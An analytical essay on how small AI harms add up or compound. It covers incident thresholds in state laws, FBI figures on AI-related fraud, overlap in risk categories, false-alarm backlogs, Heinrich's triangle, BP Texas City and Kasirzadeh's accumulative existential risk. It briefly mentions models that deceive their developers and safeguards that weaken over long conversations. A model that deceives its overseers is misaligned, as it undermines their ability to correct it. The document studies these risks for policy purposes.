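Small harms can add up to a large total without making one another worse. Suppose 40 unrelated incidents in one year each harm 30 people. Together they harm 1,200 people, but none of them meets California's or New York's definition of catastrophic risk, because both laws set a threshold of 50 victims from "a single incident".

Harms compound when their combined damage is greater than the sum of their separate effects. Someone who loses their house keys can phone a housemate, and someone who loses their phone can go home and use a laptop. Someone who loses both on the same evening is locked out and can't call anyone.

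Researchers can study each kind of harm separately and sum the results if the harms don't make one another worse. If they do, that sum will be too low, however careful each study is.

### Counting across incidents

Lawmakers could include all 1,200 victims by setting a yearly limit for each model, but they would need a rule about causation. If one in 20 victims would have escaped harm without the model, its contribution is 60 people, which is still above 50. If the figure is one in 100, its contribution is 12.

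A limit on total injuries also penalises popular models. A model with 100 million users that contributes to 60 injuries would exceed a limit of 50, while one with a million users that contributes to six would not, even though the second is ten times as dangerous per user. A regulator would need to look at the rate as well as the total.

### What fraud adds up to

In online fraud, many small events add up to very large losses. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records just over a million complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, with reported losses of $20.9 billion. The FBI labelled 22,364 of the complaints as AI-related, and these accounted for $893 million, or about 4% of all losses.

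The average loss in an AI-related complaint was about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. Investment scams made up $632 million of the AI-related total, averaging about $145,000 each. Even if a law treated all the AI-related complaints as one incident, the losses would fall just short of $1 billion.

The AI label is an unreliable measure of how many scams used AI. A complaint qualifies if it contains "a reference to" artificial intelligence, so a complaint about a fake AI company could count even if the criminal wrote every message by hand. And many victims may not notice that a criminal used AI. The FBI thinks this is common, because AI-related complaints account for only a small part of the more than $8 billion lost to investment scams. But that small share could also mean that most of those scams didn't involve AI.

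The FBI's breakdown of AI-related complaints by crime type also falls short of the total. Each complaint has only one crime type, yet the listed types add up to 13,496 complaints and about $799 million in losses, which leaves out two in five complaints and a tenth of the losses. The FBI's breakdown of all complaints has a similar gap, so the cause may be its general record-keeping rather than the AI label.

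The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British financial firms, found that scams involving AI had increased by almost 400% in a year, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA sounds alarm as AI investment scams rise nearly 400%* (2026). Some of that increase may reflect a greater readiness to mention AI. The FBI figures can't be used to confirm the trend because the bureau did not record the AI label in 2023 or 2024.

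Many victims never report a scam. Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026), an Associated Press investigation, puts reported losses at a record $15.9 billion and cites estimates of more than $500 billion a year. The higher figure would meet even the "hundreds of billions" threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, but it covers every kind of scam, with or without AI.

Most of these losses add up, since one person's loss doesn't usually increase a stranger's. The FBI describes one exception, in which criminals approach people who have already been defrauded and offer to recover their money. For those victims, the first loss makes a second more likely.

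### When laws and developers leave out the same harms

Gaps in testing could do more harm if laws use the same categories as developers. Two checks protect people better than one only if they miss different things. Suppose a developer's tests and a law each miss one in five kinds of serious harm. If their omissions are unrelated, both will miss only about one kind in 25. If the lawmakers copied the developer's list, both will miss the same one in five, and the law will cover none of the harms that the tests miss.

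There are signs of such copying. New York adopted California's figures and three kinds of conduct. The EU Code of Practice makes four risks compulsory, and most developers already choose from those four in their frameworks.

An impact left out at the start also tends to stay out. Ziosi and colleagues point out that the planning stage of risk management determines which impacts get emphasis, whom the organisation consults and how it measures success. If the plan omits animal disease, the organisation has no reason to consult a vet, who might have explained why to include it.

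Kasirzadeh (2024) argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that researchers and regulators divide AI risks into too many separate categories, such as "social", "extreme" and "existential", and that dangers can build up unnoticed between them. This problem can exist alongside its apparent opposite, the close resemblance among rules about catastrophes, because the people who apply those rules have little contact with those who study everyday harms.

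However, shared categories make it easier to compare developers' results, and they let regulators pool a small number of experts. Lawmakers and companies may also have chosen the same categories because they found the same evidence persuasive.

Many other checks use different categories, which is a better reason to doubt that the problem is severe. Criminal law applies even when there is only one victim, the EU's rules on serious incidents cover a single death, and developers' refusal tests include violence and self-harm. Other experts also rank the dangers differently. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), by a group of Chinese and international contributors, lists crime, unreliable information and failures of critical systems as the most pressing concerns, ahead of catastrophic risks.

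The gaps therefore overlap mainly in the rules about testing before release. To count the harms they affect, someone would have to list serious harms and check each against every framework and law.

### False alarms and limited staff

False alarms can delay the response to real emergencies, and the delay can grow much faster than the number of alarms. Suppose that an inspection team can check ten reports a day on average, takes them in order, and receives them at random times. A standard formula from the mathematics of queues gives the average time between a report's arrival and the end of the check:

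Average time in days = 1 / (checks the team can do per day − reports that arrive per day)

The average time is about five hours with five reports a day, one day with nine, and two days with nine and a half. If ten or more arrive each day, the backlog keeps growing.

The time each check takes matters just as much. If realistic fakes made every check take 10% longer, the team could finish only about 9.1 a day. With nine reports arriving each day, the average time from a report's arrival to the end of its check would rise from one day to 11.

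Most of the evidence that false alarms strain responders predates generative AI. Neither the records of false alarms after the 2001 anthrax letters nor the accounts of the Lancaster bridge picture show how much longer anyone with a real emergency had to wait.

Emergency services put apparent threats to life first, and they can ask neighbouring services for help. These measures protect them well against trivial false alarms, but less well against convincing ones, which look like emergencies that should come first. AI may also help staff check reports faster, so it could increase their capacity as well as their workload.

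### Whether small accidents warn of large ones

In many industries, safety managers study small accidents because they expect to find the causes of large ones. If this works for AI, failing to record smaller incidents also makes catastrophes harder to prevent.

The idea goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who used insurance industry data in the 1930s. According to *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide*, he proposed that for every accident with a major injury there are 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. The layered diagram of these numbers is now called Heinrich's triangle. The theory still influences safety work on railways and building sites, according to *Detection of Common Causes between Air Traffic Serious and Major Incidents*.

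Heinrich's triangle is the claim that small accidents outnumber large ones in a regular proportion and that both have similar causes. If the causes are similar, a company can prevent deaths by fixing whatever leads to cuts and near misses. Nobody can check Heinrich's own ratio, because his original data are no longer available.

Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, tested whether smaller incidents predict deaths at more than 25,000 American mines between 2000 and 2012. They compared the incidents at each mine in one year with whether it had a fatal accident in the next. The table shows how much each additional incident multiplied the odds of a fatal accident:

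| Type of incident | Considered on its own | After accounting for hours worked and the other types |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted working days | 1.10 | 1.01 (not statistically significant) |
| Other reportable injury | 1.19 | 1.01 (not statistically significant) |
| Reportable incident without injury | 1.08 | 1.02 |

The effects shrink in the last column largely because mines with more working hours tend to have more accidents of every kind. Near misses still predict deaths slightly in that column, where 16 of them raise the odds of a death about as much as one disabling injury. About three-quarters of the near misses were falls of rock from the roof or the working face, which could easily have killed someone.

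The pattern looked more like Heinrich's triangle when Yorio and Moore grouped mines by the number of working days lost or restricted. After accounting for hours worked, mines with more than 100 such days had 2.69 times the odds of a fatal accident the following year, compared with mines that had none. Mines with 16 days or fewer had no higher odds. They conclude that there is no fixed ratio, but that reducing smaller incidents should reduce deaths by an unknown amount.

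The study didn't test whether the small and fatal accidents had the same causes. A badly run mine might have more of both, but for different reasons, and then fixing the causes of the small accidents wouldn't save lives.

Research is mixed on whether fatal and less severe accidents have the same causes. *Fatal and non fatal occupational accidents identical versus differential causation* compared 20 fatal accidents with 79 other serious ones and found that the fatal ones differed in type and contributing factors. The sample is small and contains no minor accidents. Yorio and Moore cite another study that found different causes and one that found consistent causes. They also cite a critic of Heinrich who argued that deaths often occur without warning from smaller incidents.

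### The wrong warnings at Texas City

The March 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery shows what can go wrong when a company tracks the wrong small accidents. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) blamed organisational and safety failures at every level of the company.

BP had measured safety at its Texas City site by counting personal injuries. Carolyn Merritt, the former head of the US Chemical Safety Board, said this gave a misleading picture of how well the company controlled its industrial processes, according to ICIS's *BP Texas City explosion may lead to major changes in process safety* (2007). But BP had also neglected more useful warnings. Managers often failed to investigate incidents effectively, according to a summary of the board's findings in *The US Chemical Safety Board* (2019).

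Attention to small accidents can make large ones harder to prevent. Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP* cites one of the board's investigators, who said that the federal workplace safety agency's focus on sites with high injury rates had reduced its attention to rarer, catastrophic accidents. This is a good reason for AI developers to keep dedicated tests for catastrophes, whatever else they record.

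The most useful smaller AI incidents are probably those in which a safeguard failed. Evaluators might learn little about pandemic risk from the knowledge a model shared in a domestic poisoning, but they could learn much more if they found that its safeguards weakened over a long conversation, because the same weakness might help a more dangerous user. A developer that treats the case only as ordinary crime could miss this.

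This remains an inference from mines and refineries. Researchers can't yet repeat Yorio and Moore's study for AI catastrophes because they would need a record of past ones. They could start with a smaller question, such as whether safeguard failures in one version of a model predict serious misuse of the next.

Some of the necessary reporting exists. California requires developers to report certain cases in which a model deceives them, even if nobody gets hurt. But the World Internet Conference found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

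### Kasirzadeh's account of accumulative risk

The most far-reaching claim about compounding is that many smaller harms from AI could together cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity never recovers. Kasirzadeh contrasts this "accumulative" version with a "decisive" one, in which a superintelligent AI system causes a sudden disaster. In the accumulative version, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until an event it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

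Kasirzadeh bases the second version on systems analysis, which studies how the parts of a system affect one another. A disturbance spreads from one part to the parts connected to it. It grows if those parts build on its errors or if its effects feed back to the source. For example, a government might use AI to expand surveillance, citizens might resist, and the government might respond with still more surveillance, weakening democratic institutions each time. Beyond some threshold, a small additional disturbance can abruptly change the whole system.

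Whether damage accumulates depends on how fast people repair it. Suppose 100 new potholes appear in a town every winter. If the road crew fixes half of all the potholes each year, the number left at the end of the year settles at about 100. If the crew can fix only 90 a year, the number rises by ten every year. If bad roads also slow the crew down, the number rises faster each year. Kasirzadeh's hypothesis is closest to the last case, except that the damage eventually becomes irreversible.

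Her evidence for the mechanism comes from other fields. Small faults have spread through power grids and automated financial markets, and climate scientists study thresholds beyond which change becomes abrupt. For AI, she offers a thought experiment set in 2040, which illustrates the hypothesis but can't show that it is true. The World Internet Conference writes that AI risks can "accumulate, interact and amplify one another", but it describes its conclusions as scholarly interpretations.

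Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and gives COVID-19 as an example of a local crisis that quickly disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that harm can spread through a connected world, but much weaker evidence that the harm would be permanent, since trade and travel resumed. Connections also let countries share vaccines, money and expertise.

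Institutions sometimes become stronger after damage. Britain and the United States passed new laws against hoaxes after the anthrax letters, and Britain's foot-and-mouth epidemic led the country's auditors to call for better contingency plans. If people learn from small harms faster than the harms weaken them, they will become more resilient.

Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is real, and that ignoring it would make a model simpler but less accurate. She wants researchers to look for early warning signs and to test the hypothesis with simulations and historical data. Until they do, the hypothesis will be hard to refute, because almost any series of small harms could be the start of a collapse. She leaves open how different feedback loops interact and where the critical thresholds lie.

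The hypothesis would still matter in a weaker form, which Kasirzadeh allows for, where the accumulated harm is catastrophic but not existential. Researchers could look for signs of this much sooner. For example, they could check whether places with more AI-related fraud later show lower trust in banks or the police, and whether that lower trust leads to further losses. The FBI's figures can't be used for this because they cover complaints and money but not trust.

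Kasirzadeh recommends central oversight of the most advanced AI development and a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share what they find. Financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system in a similar way. Such a network would be useful even if the harms only added up without making one another worse, since it could count the victims of 40 separate incidents that no single regulator would connect.
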